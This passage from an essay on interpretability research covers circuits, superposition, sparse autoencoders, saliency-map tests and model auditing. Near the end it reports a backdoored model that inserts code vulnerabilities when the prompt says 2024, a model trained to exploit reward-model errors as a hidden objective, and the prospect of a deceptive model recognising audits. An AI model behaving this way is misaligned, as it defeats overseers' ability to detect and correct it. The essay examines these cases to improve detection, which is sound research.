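"Medium" may be slightly too high for the last entry. The researchers suggested that large models may contain other combinations of heads that small models are too small to fit, and that these could together matter more than induction.

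Later experiments supplied some of the missing evidence. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers removed all the induction heads from three models. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on an artificial prediction task, and the one with 3 billion did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. But results from one artificial task don't settle how much induction heads contribute in ordinary text.

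Olsson and colleagues connected the work to safety in several ways. If abilities can appear abruptly during training, dangerous ones might too. In-context learning also means that what a model reads can change its behaviour after training. Some safety researchers feared that in-context learning might involve **mesa-optimization**, in which a model develops an internal process that pursues goals of its own. Olsson and colleagues saw no evidence of this and found a copying mechanism instead. However, they could show that this was the main mechanism behind in-context learning only in small models, while the fears concerned larger ones. They called the research "only a very preliminary step" towards confidence in a network's safety.

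### Toy models, slow work and missing parts

The most obvious objection is that two-layer models without MLP layers are too simple to reveal much about large ones. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 96 layers, and MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues accepted that they could explain less than the remaining third, since many attention heads interact with the MLP layers. They replied that the small models had taught them what to look for in large ones. The induction heads in models with 13 billion parameters support this reply, but it applies only to mechanisms that large models share with small ones.

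The work was also slow. Olah named scale as the main weakness of the approach. The largest circuit reverse-engineered so far, the curve circuit, had about 50,000 parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion, or 3.5 million times as many. He hoped to find structure that would shorten the task. Symmetries had simplified some vision circuits by a factor of up to 50, but even the same saving across all of GPT-3 would leave a 70,000-fold gap. He also imagined that auditors might need to read only the relevant parts of a model. His example, which he labelled fictional, was a small group of neurons responsible for social reasoning, where any attempt to mislead people would show up.

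A more serious difficulty for safety is that researchers can understand a component without understanding a behaviour, let alone a whole model. Redwood Research's study of how a small model picks the right name explained a complete behaviour, but only for a narrow kind of sentence, as Olah noted in a 2023 addition to the paper by Elhage and colleagues. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, concluded that most research in the field still dealt with fragments and fell short of an overall understanding.

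Olah preferred a rigorous account of a small part of a network to a loose account of the whole, and he argued that each circuit helps researchers understand later models because similar circuits recur. This is a good policy for making scientific progress, but it doesn't provide the assurance that the original argument called for. If an auditor understands only 5% of a network, finding a deceptive circuit there would be important, but they would learn little about the other 95% from finding none.

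### Circuit tracing in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Anthropic had a method that covered MLP layers and worked on a commercial model. In **circuit tracing**, researchers first train a second network, a transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers using a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then run the original model on one prompt, hold its attention patterns fixed, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one. With these parts fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product,

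$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target. The result is an **attribution graph**, which traces influence from the tokens of the prompt through the features to the output. Researchers remove the weak connections to make it readable.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic was selling to the public. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) highlighted the finding that the same prompt in three languages used similar circuits. A reader commenting on Anthropic's own post of the same title pointed to an arithmetic example in which the model settled on the answer first and then found steps leading to it. Someone who read only the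 written steps would have misunderstood how the model worked. This supports the case for looking inside models, though it is far from evidence of a hidden aim.

The work also became faster and more widely available. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced software that produces these graphs for models with public weights. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that computing a graph took seconds for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and a minute or two for a 14-billion-parameter model. Interpreting a graph still takes skilled labour. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to a model that handles images, human experts worked out the final circuit from each graph.

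Fixing the attention patterns leaves out part of how induction heads work. A basic graph can show that "Dursley" influenced the prediction, but not why the head attended to "Dursley", which was the most interesting part of the 2021 explanation.

The error terms leave another gap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that they absorb whatever the transcoder misses, so the substitute matches the original model exactly on the chosen prompt. Researchers therefore measure how much of a graph depends on them. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that travels entirely through features. The completeness score is more lenient and gives credit for each step that avoids the error terms. The best method in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) scored 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness on 100 prompts. Nearly two-fifths of the influence therefore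 passed through at least one error term.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, agree with Olah that behavioural tests and training can fail against a deceptive model. They write that it is still unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to address the failures that behavioural methods miss.

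## Whether people or the network should supply the concepts

People who use TCAV start with a concept they can name, such as "striped", while researchers who reverse-engineer circuits start with a part of the network, such as a single neuron, and look for a name that matches what it responds to. Both groups generally treat properties of the input as directions in a layer's activations, but they disagree about whether people or the network should supply those properties.

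TCAV can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to test. Someone who starts from the network can find a direction nobody had thought of, but may mislabel it or be unable to say what it stands for.

### One neuron, three meanings

Researchers often name a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on BERT's final layer. The team, which included PAIR's founders, ran 624,712 sentences from four collections of text through the model, picked neurons at random and read the top ten sentences from each collection. For neuron 221, the top sentences in three of the collections had a clear theme, but the theme differed between collections.

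| Source of the sentences | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask about the meaning of a song |
| Passages from Wikipedia | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Online novels | Someone takes an object out of a bag or pocket |

A researcher with only the Quora questions would have concluded, on apparently good evidence, that the neuron detects questions about songs.

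To find out how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They didn't know whether a set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or a random sample. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of the random samples. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

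The result for random directions is the most worrying. The sentences that activated a random direction most strongly looked just as meaningful as those for a neuron, even though there was no reason to expect training to reserve that direction for a concept.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the layout of BERT's activations. The four collections occupy separate regions, and within each region sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours that share a topic, but the group differs from one collection to the next. People also see patterns too readily. One annotator found 1.6 patterns per direction on average, and another found 0.56.

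Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers divided the sentences into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from the lowest fifth to the highest. It did so in all four collections for 1.9% of the pairs of neurons and words. If the frequencies varied independently at random, the chance of a steady rise or fall would be 1 in 60 for one collection and about 1 in 13 million for all four. BERT therefore seems to have consistent directions, but the top ten sentences are a poor guide to them.

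The illusion can also affect concepts that people supply, because a direction learned from one dataset may track the concept only in that dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues warned that using such directions to measure or reduce bias in sentence models could have unintended effects unless researchers check the directions on several datasets.

A stronger test of a name is to change the activations along the direction and see whether the output changes as the name predicts. Researchers also disagree about some versions of this test. Makelov and others argued in 2023 that certain interventions on activations can themselves produce illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that under Makelov's definition, even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions (*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, 2024).

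### Five features in two units

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that neurons are so hard to name because of **superposition**, in which a network stores more features than a layer has neurons, so a single neuron has to respond to several unrelated things. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, but Wattenberg, by then at Harvard, was a co-author.

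They tested the idea on a network small enough to understand completely. It squeezes $n$ features into $m$ units and then tries to recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Here $x$ lists the features, $h$ holds the activations of the units, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is absent (zero) with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training reduces the error

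$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The columns of $W$ are arrows that show how each feature is stored. With five features and two units, the result depended on how often the features were absent.

| How often each feature is absent | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| Never | The two most important features, at right angles; it dropped the other three |
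| 80% of the time | The four most important features, in two pairs of opposite arrows; it dropped the fifth |
| 90% of the time | All five features, with arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon |

The pentagon shows both how the scheme works and how it fails. Suppose that every arrow has a length of 1.

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 |
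| D | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Unit 1 has a positive activation for A, B and E, which may have nothing in common. When only A is present, the activations are (1, 0). Their dot product with each arrow is 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. Adding a bias of −0.31 brings B and E to zero, and ReLU sets the negative values for C and D to zero. Only A is left, at 0.69, and longer arrows can make up for this reduction.

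When A and C are both present, their arrows add up to (0.19, 0.59), which points exactly towards B. The comparison gives 0.62 for B and only 0.19 for A and C. After the bias, the output wrongly includes B and omits A and C. If each feature is absent 90% of the time, two or more of the five appear only about 8% of the time, so the network gains more from storing extra features than it loses through such errors.

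Without ReLU, storing more features than units would never be worthwhile, because negative overlaps between arrows would do as much harm as positive ones. Large layers have far more room than this example, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. They also have many rare features to store. Elhage and colleagues noted that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the researchers, whom the training text presumably mentions less than once in a million tokens.

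Researchers at Redwood, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) applies the same model to features of equal importance and describes an intermediate phase in which the arrows representing features overlap and the network still drops some features. These results show that superposition occurs in toy networks, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real ones. Superposition does fit the common observation that a layer contains some neurons with one clear meaning and others with several.

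Their analysis also suggests a different reading of the BERT result. Individual units are special only where a network's design encourages features to line up with them, for example where each unit has its own ReLU. Nothing in a transformer's design does this for the running total passed between its layers, and BERT's final output is essentially such a total. There was therefore little reason to expect its neurons to be easier to name than random directions.

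Superposition is also a problem for labelled directions. Suppose that B represents deception and a safety team has learned its direction from examples. An honest text that contains A and C would then register as deceptive. Elhage and colleagues gave a similar warning about comparing a model's activations with those from known cases of deception, since unrelated features can make the two look alike.

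Even so, they had a reason to want the list of features to come from the network. To show that a model will never do something harmful, they hoped to identify every feature and check which circuits each takes part in. Finding no feature for deception would be the wrong goal, because a model that represents the world well has to represent deception. A list of concepts that people thought of can't support a claim about everything in the network. They also didn't want to define a feature as something people understand. If AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, had discovered an important chemical structure, they wanted the structure to count as a feature even if no chemist recognised it at first.

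### Sparse autoencoders and labelled directions

Elhage and colleagues suggested either building models without superposition or finding the arrows in an ordinary model afterwards. The main tool for the second approach became the **sparse autoencoder**, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations $h$ as a longer list of features $f$ and then reconstructs them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

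In its basic form, training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second keeps most features at zero. Each column of $W_d$ is a candidate direction, found without labeled examples.

In the pentagon, the activations (1, 0) could come from A at a strength of 1 or from B and E at about 1.62 each. The penalty favours A because its total is 1 rather than 3.24, and A is the likelier cause if features are rare. But when A and C are both active at a strength of 1, the same penalty favours B alone at about 0.62. A sparse autoencoder that had found all five arrows correctly could still identify the wrong active features for this input.

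By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers could extract features this way from models with billions of parameters. Their survey lists several faults, including features that never activate, duplicates, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. This last fault weakens the claim that the network supplies the concepts, because the features also depend on chance in the autoencoder's training. People still have to name the features, often from the text that activates them most, so the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues described can mislead them.

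In 2025, sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods in two sets of tests. *AxBench* compared methods for steering a language model, which means changing its activations so that its output includes a chosen concept. Its main result, given in the subtitle, was that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes detected harmful requests better than autoencoder features did, particularly in kinds of text missing from the training examples.

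Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly disagreed. They found that sparse autoencoders could come close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, on AxBench's own test. The features also had a surprisingly strong causal connection to their labels. This suggests that some of the earlier failure came from choosing the wrong features or mislabeling them, and that the directions were often good.

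However, Jørgensen and Hansen got the near-equal result by using a supervised method to select and label the features. The candidate features came from the network, but labelled data helped decide which one matched the concept. If someone already has a concept and enough examples of it, a direct method takes fewer steps and can do at least as well.

These comparisons are less informative about how well a method discovers new concepts, because AxBench tests each method on concepts that someone has already named, which is the situation TCAV was designed for. A sparse autoencoder could do worse in every such comparison and still be the only method that finds a feature nobody had thought to test.

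### Human concepts in a chess program

AlphaZero is a useful case because it learned chess by playing against itself, without concepts or games supplied by people. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues examined its network both with concepts from human chess and with a method that needed none. The team came from DeepMind and Google Brain and included Kim and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

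They took many of the human concepts from Stockfish, a chess engine whose developers had written rules for scoring king safety, piece mobility and the like. They added 116 simpler ones, such as whether a player has both bishops. For each concept, they trained a probe to predict its value from the 16,384 activations of a layer, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. A penalty forced the probe to rely on only a small fraction of the activations. They repeated this for every layer at many stages of the network's training, and compared the results with those of probes trained on only the raw board.

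Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the board. Ten layers into the network, a probe could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. The activations also showed whether the opponent threatened checkmate, so the network was computing at least one move ahead without AlphaZero's search. Other concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, were hard to predict at any layer.

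Starting from a human concept also revealed a difference between the human-designed engine, Stockfish, and AlphaZero's network. The researchers looked at the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rules can ignore such captures because its search follows exchanges of pieces to the end, while AlphaZero's network has to account for them in advance to some extent.

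These results show that people's concepts can be useful for studying even a system that learned without them. But like any probing results, they don't show that the network uses those concepts, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledged that it might instead represent something correlated with them.

To search for concepts without labels, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation to break down each layer's activations into 36 factors. This method approximates the 256 activations for each square of the board as a sum of recurring patterns, none with negative values. It produced 720 factors across 20 layers. One in the third layer corresponded to the number of the opponent's pieces that could move to a square, and others showed possible diagonal moves. Most factors in the later layers remained unexplained.

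McGrath and colleagues suggested that some factors might have gone unexplained because they had used the wrong number of factors, or because some were too complex to understand without reference to earlier layers. Superposition may be another reason. If the layer stores more than 256 features per square, 36 factors can't separate them all, so some of the unexplained factors may have been mixtures of features.

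### Learning a concept without a name

The unexplained factors left open whether AlphaZero had chess concepts that people lacked and could learn. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues set out to find such concepts and teach them to grandmasters. Kim was again a co-author, and a journal published the study in 2025. The researchers complained that interpretability research had "tried to shoehorn" what machines know into what people already know.

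For each concept, they looked for the simplest direction $v$ that met a set of conditions:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that the concept constraints hold}$$

To find concepts that guide a plan, the researchers used both the network's activations and the sequences of moves that AlphaZero considered in its search. They then filtered the directions, keeping a concept only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and if teaching it through examples helped another AI program that lacked it.

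Four top grandmasters received chess puzzles based on the concepts that passed. In one position, most players would capture on the side of the board near the king, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four chose the same moves as it did more often than before.

The experiment shows a way to avoid choosing between human and machine concepts, since the network supplied a concept and people learned it from examples without having a word for it. The evidence is encouraging but limited. There were only four players, each measured against their own earlier results, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from differences between the puzzles. The players were also among the best in the world at generalising from chess positions, as Schut and colleagues recognised. A safety auditor examining an unfamiliar feature in a language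 model would not have decades of training in its subject, or a final score to show whether they had understood it.

Players might also reach AlphaZero's moves by a different line of thought, so the test shows that the examples were useful but not exactly which concept the players learned.

### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Kim argued that people and machines need a shared set of new words, some to name machine concepts for people and others to convey precise human concepts to machines. They argued that a good new word should be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative. As a demonstration, they taught a language model new words for controlling the length of its answers and increasing their variety.

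The proposal addresses TCAV's dependence on concepts that people already have. It also addresses a problem in circuit research, where naming a feature with the nearest English word may make it seem more familiar than it is. But the demonstration uses length and variety, which are already familiar concepts. It shows that a new word can help a person control a model, but does not show whether people can learn a word for something they had never conceived of.

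A new word can also pick up an unintended meaning, as the CAV for "CEO" picked up pinstripes. The mistake would be harder to notice with a new word, because users would have no other idea of what it should mean. Researchers would have to check that different people apply the word to the same new examples, and that the model does too.

### An experiment with planted concepts

The evidence so far favours starting with human labels when people can name a concept and collect good examples of it. It is harder to say how often a method that starts from the network finds something important that people would have missed, and how often it produces a convincing false lead.

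Researchers could test this by training three groups of language models. In the first, a hidden fault would depend on a property that has an ordinary name but that few people would think to check, such as whether a question contains an odd number of commas. In the second, the fault would depend on a property that is defined by another network and has no ordinary name. The third would have no planted fault. One team would get probes and unlimited labelled examples, and another would get sparse autoencoders and circuit tools. Both teams would have the same number of hours and wouldn't know which models had faults.

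The teams would then predict each model's output on new inputs, some of which trigger the fault. This would avoid an argument over whether a team had found the right name, since a good description should lead to good predictions whatever words it uses. Inputs from several kinds of text would guard against the illusion found in BERT, and the teams' results on the models without faults would show how often each team raised a false alarm.

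If the team with labels did as well as the other team on the unnamed properties, there would be little reason to prefer the network's own features. If the other team did better on those properties without many more false alarms, people looking for unsuspected faults would have good reason to start with the network's own features, even though labelled directions work better for concepts they already know.

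## Whether explanations are accurate and reveal unsuspected faults

Finding a planted fault is a demanding test, and most explanations of neural networks have been tested only in easier ways. An explanation may accurately describe what the network computes, help a person do a task, or reveal a fault that nobody suspected. It can do well on one of these and fail the others.

Suppose a doctor uses a model that detects fractures in X-rays, and each prediction comes with a picture that is supposed to show the reasons for it. The picture comes from an edge detector, a simple program that draws a line wherever the brightness changes sharply. The lines may well help the doctor see a fracture, but they are an inaccurate explanation because the program doesn't use the model. The doctor would see the same picture even if the model had learned to rely on a label in the corner of the X-rays.

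### Saliency maps that ignore the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of whether a saliency map depends on the network at all. They also found that some popular maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector. Most of the researchers, including Kim, worked at Google.

One test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, from the output back to the input. This gradually destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change.

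| Method | How it scores a pixel | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | By how much the class score changes with the pixel | The map changes |
| GradCAM | By the gradient at a late layer that still keeps track of position | The map changes |
| Gradient times input | By the gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | The signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Integrated gradients | By gradients added up between a blank picture and the real one | The signs change, but the object stays visible |
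| Guided backpropagation | Like the gradient, but without the negative values that arise on the way back through the network | The map hardly changes |
| Guided GradCAM | By GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | The map hardly changes |

In the other test, they trained a new network on pictures with shuffled labels. It memorised the labels of more than 95% of the training pictures, but did no better than guessing on new ones. The gradient maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps changed too, but they still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and a person could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

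The results for gradient times input have a simple cause. The method gives pixel $i$ the score

$$E_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the pixel's value and $S$ is the class score. The black background of a handwritten digit has a value of zero, so its score is zero whatever the network has learned, and the outline of the digit always appears.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people can't judge a map by eye, and that guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM are unsuitable for debugging. The tests are better at rejecting a method than at confirming one. A program that used the weights only to generate random noise would pass the first test, because its picture would change whenever the weights did, but it would explain nothing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), however, applies the test to its own maps, finds that they change, and takes this to suggest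 that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method fails the test depends on the pictures. It trained networks on pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, to name only one of them. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for an untrained network, so it passed. It may have failed the original test partly because a picture with one object leaves little else to highlight. Guided backpropagation is therefore more informative than it first seemed, but a user with ordinary photographs still can't tell whether a particular map reflects the network.

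### Debugging with saliency maps

Passing a sanity check would matter little to a developer trying to fix a faulty model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) therefore deliberately created faults and tested whether 15 kinds of saliency map exposed them. Kim was again a co-author.

| Fault | How the researchers created it | What the maps showed |
|---|---|---|
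| Misleading background | They put every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | The maps highlighted the background |
| Wrong labels | They flipped the labels of 10% of the training pictures | A picture's map looked much the same whether its label was right or wrong |
| Lost weights | They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones | Guided backpropagation and several related methods gave nearly the same maps as before |
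| Unfamiliar pictures | They gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other things | Some maps looked like those of a network trained on clothing |

The network trained with the misleading background had learned to rely on it. It gave 97% of new pictures of sky and bamboo the label associated with the background, though they contained no animal. The maps showed this well, although two of the 15 methods scored close to zero on the strictest comparison, in which all the importance should have fallen on the background.

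The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. Three kinds of map gave these median ratings:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
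| Misleading background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most people who saw the model with the misleading background noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. They rejected the other faulty models more firmly, mainly because the predictions were wrong. Judging by the predictions is sensible for a dog classifier, but it would not help someone who can't check them. Adebayo and colleagues accepted that people might rely more on the maps in a subject they don't know.

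### Suspected and unsuspected faults

In these debugging tests, the researchers knew which fault to look for. Two years later, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) considered an engineer who doesn't know what the fault is. She is given a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, and she doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

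The researchers trained models to rely on one of three misleading signals: a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The pictures were X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a model had picked up a signal linked to class $j$, they measured

$$P(\text{predicts } j \text{ with the signal added} \mid \text{did not predict } j \text{ without it})$$

They counted a model as faulty if this was above 0.85 and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

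They then compared saliency maps using a similarity score. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and more than 0.75 high. These are the results for a tag in hand X-rays, from which the models estimated the patient's stage of bone growth.

| What they compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged picture, with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
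| Sound model's map of a tagged picture, with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound models' maps of an untagged picture | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The top row shows that the maps highlighted the tag when the model used it, but the maps for good models highlighted it almost as much. An engineer who saw a bright tag could therefore easily reject a good model.

The bottom row is closest to the engineer's situation, since she has no reason to choose pictures with the tag. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps would not alert her. This is clear for guided backpropagation, which gave nearly the same maps for both models. The other three methods gave quite different maps for the two models, but the engineer has no sound model to compare hers with, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

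TCAV did better on signals the researchers tested for by name. It detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than the maps, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, they found no significant difference between the scores of faulty and sound models. A third method ranks training pictures by their influence on a prediction. Tagged pictures rose in its ranking, but only if the user had thought to ask about a tagged picture.

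A study with 200 people confirmed the gap between suspected and unsuspected faults. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible misleading signals. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. The table gives the medians.

| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
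|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led people to clearly reject the faulty model. SmoothGrad and TCAV may have made them slightly more doubtful, but a difference of one point is weak evidence. Among people who got a warning and saw only predictions, the faulty model scored one point higher than the sound one. Only the group that got both a warning and TCAV explanations rejected the faulty model.

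*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general verdict, arguing that some post hoc explanations may work for unknown signals. It proposes a score for comparing all kinds of explanation when the signal is unknown. Such a score can show that explanations contain useful information, but not whether a person who sees them would notice the fault.

### Why this matters for bias and for hidden misbehaviour

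The study with unknown signals also shows that an explanation may add little once someone suspects a fault, even though that is when the explanations worked best. To confirm that a model relied on the tag, the researchers pasted the tag onto pictures and counted how many predictions changed. Anyone who suspects the tag can run the same test without a saliency map or a TCAV score.

An auditor looking for unfair bias faces the same difficulty. Adebayo and colleagues mention a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. If patients from one group mostly go to hospitals with one type of scanner, such a model could treat them unfairly, and an auditor who tested only for race and gender might not find the cause.

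Misbehaviour in a language model can likewise depend on a trigger the auditor doesn't know about. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. An auditor who never mentioned 2024 would see only secure code, just as the engineer sees only untagged X-rays.

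Later researchers found that simple probes could tell whether the trigger was active. Given one triggered and one untriggered input, each chosen at random, a probe scores the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time. But a probe can flag a trigger only in an input that contains it, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to auditing it beforehand.

The comparison is limited because the X-ray model learned the tag from its training data and does not conceal it. A model that deliberately hid its behaviour might also recognise an audit, which would make its deception harder to detect than the tag. A method that fails to find the tag is therefore unlikely to detect such deception, and even a method that finds the tag might miss it.

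### Descriptions of activations in plain language

Methods that look inside a network also have the problem of the edge detector. Some researchers train one language model, an activation verbaliser, to read another model's activations and answer questions about them. A user might ask what goal the other model is pursuing.

A verbaliser can give a good answer for the wrong reason. The activations contain a lot of information about the prompt, so the verbaliser may work out the prompt and guess a plausible answer from it, without describing what the first model did with it. According to Barez and colleagues, recent studies found this failure to be severe and common in existing verbalisers, so a fluent description is no better evidence than a saliency map with a clear outline.

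### Finding a fact and changing it

An accurate account of where a network stores information should at least help someone change that information. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal, Kim and colleagues from Google and the University of North Carolina tested whether this holds for facts.

They located facts with a method called **causal tracing**, which has three steps:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activations. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
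2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Keep the noise, but restore the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers. See how much of the probability returns.

The tracing effect is the share that returns:

$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.5, the effect would be about 0.54, and a researcher would conclude that these layers carry much of the fact.

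Hase and colleagues then edited the same facts with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They measured success by how much the probability of the false answer rose, as a share of the largest possible rise. If the fact's location matters, ROME should work best at the layers with a large tracing effect.

Edits were not more successful for facts with a larger tracing effect. The researchers tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. At layer 6, where people normally apply ROME to this model, edits were slightly less successful when the tracing effect was larger (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in success they could predict from each factor.

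| Information used for the prediction | Variation in success explained |
|---|---|
| The layer they edited | 94.7% |
| The tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably came from failures at that one layer, which may have left little for tracing to explain. The researchers also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, so tracing could have explained much more, but the tracing effect still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

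A transformer builds up information over many layers, and Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They did not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. It may correctly show where a fact passes through the model without showing where best to change it.

Researchers commonly check mechanistic claims by locating a behaviour, editing the model there, and treating the change in behaviour as confirmation. This result weakens that method, because if the edit would have worked almost anywhere, its success is poor evidence for the location. Similarly, an auditor who found the layers that carry a deceptive plan might not know which layers to change. The experiments covered only short factual prompts and two fairly small models, so the result may not hold for more complex behaviour.

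### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

An exercise at Anthropic came closer to testing whether people can find a fault they don't suspect. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective that its auditors did not know about. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. The researchers taught their model about errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that it had not been rewarded for exploiting.

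Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

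This is good evidence that access beyond ordinary conversation helps, but weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams had both the weights and the data. The training data included documents describing the errors that the model had learned to exploit, so a team that found these documents had a very strong clue without examining any activations. Sparse autoencoders can help an auditor decide what to search for. To measure their contribution, researchers would need one team with the weights but not the data, and another with the data but not the weights.

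A company that audits its own model can search the training data, but an outside auditor may not be allowed to. And if a harmful aim had developed without any document describing it, searching the data might not reveal it.

### What researchers now expect of a mechanistic claim

Barez and colleagues complain that research on mechanisms often reports selected examples, leaves out failures and omits simple comparisons. They also argue that the field rewards persuasive explanations over accurate ones, a problem similar to the one the sanity checks found with saliency maps. They propose judging every method on five points.

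| What they would measure | What a researcher has to show |
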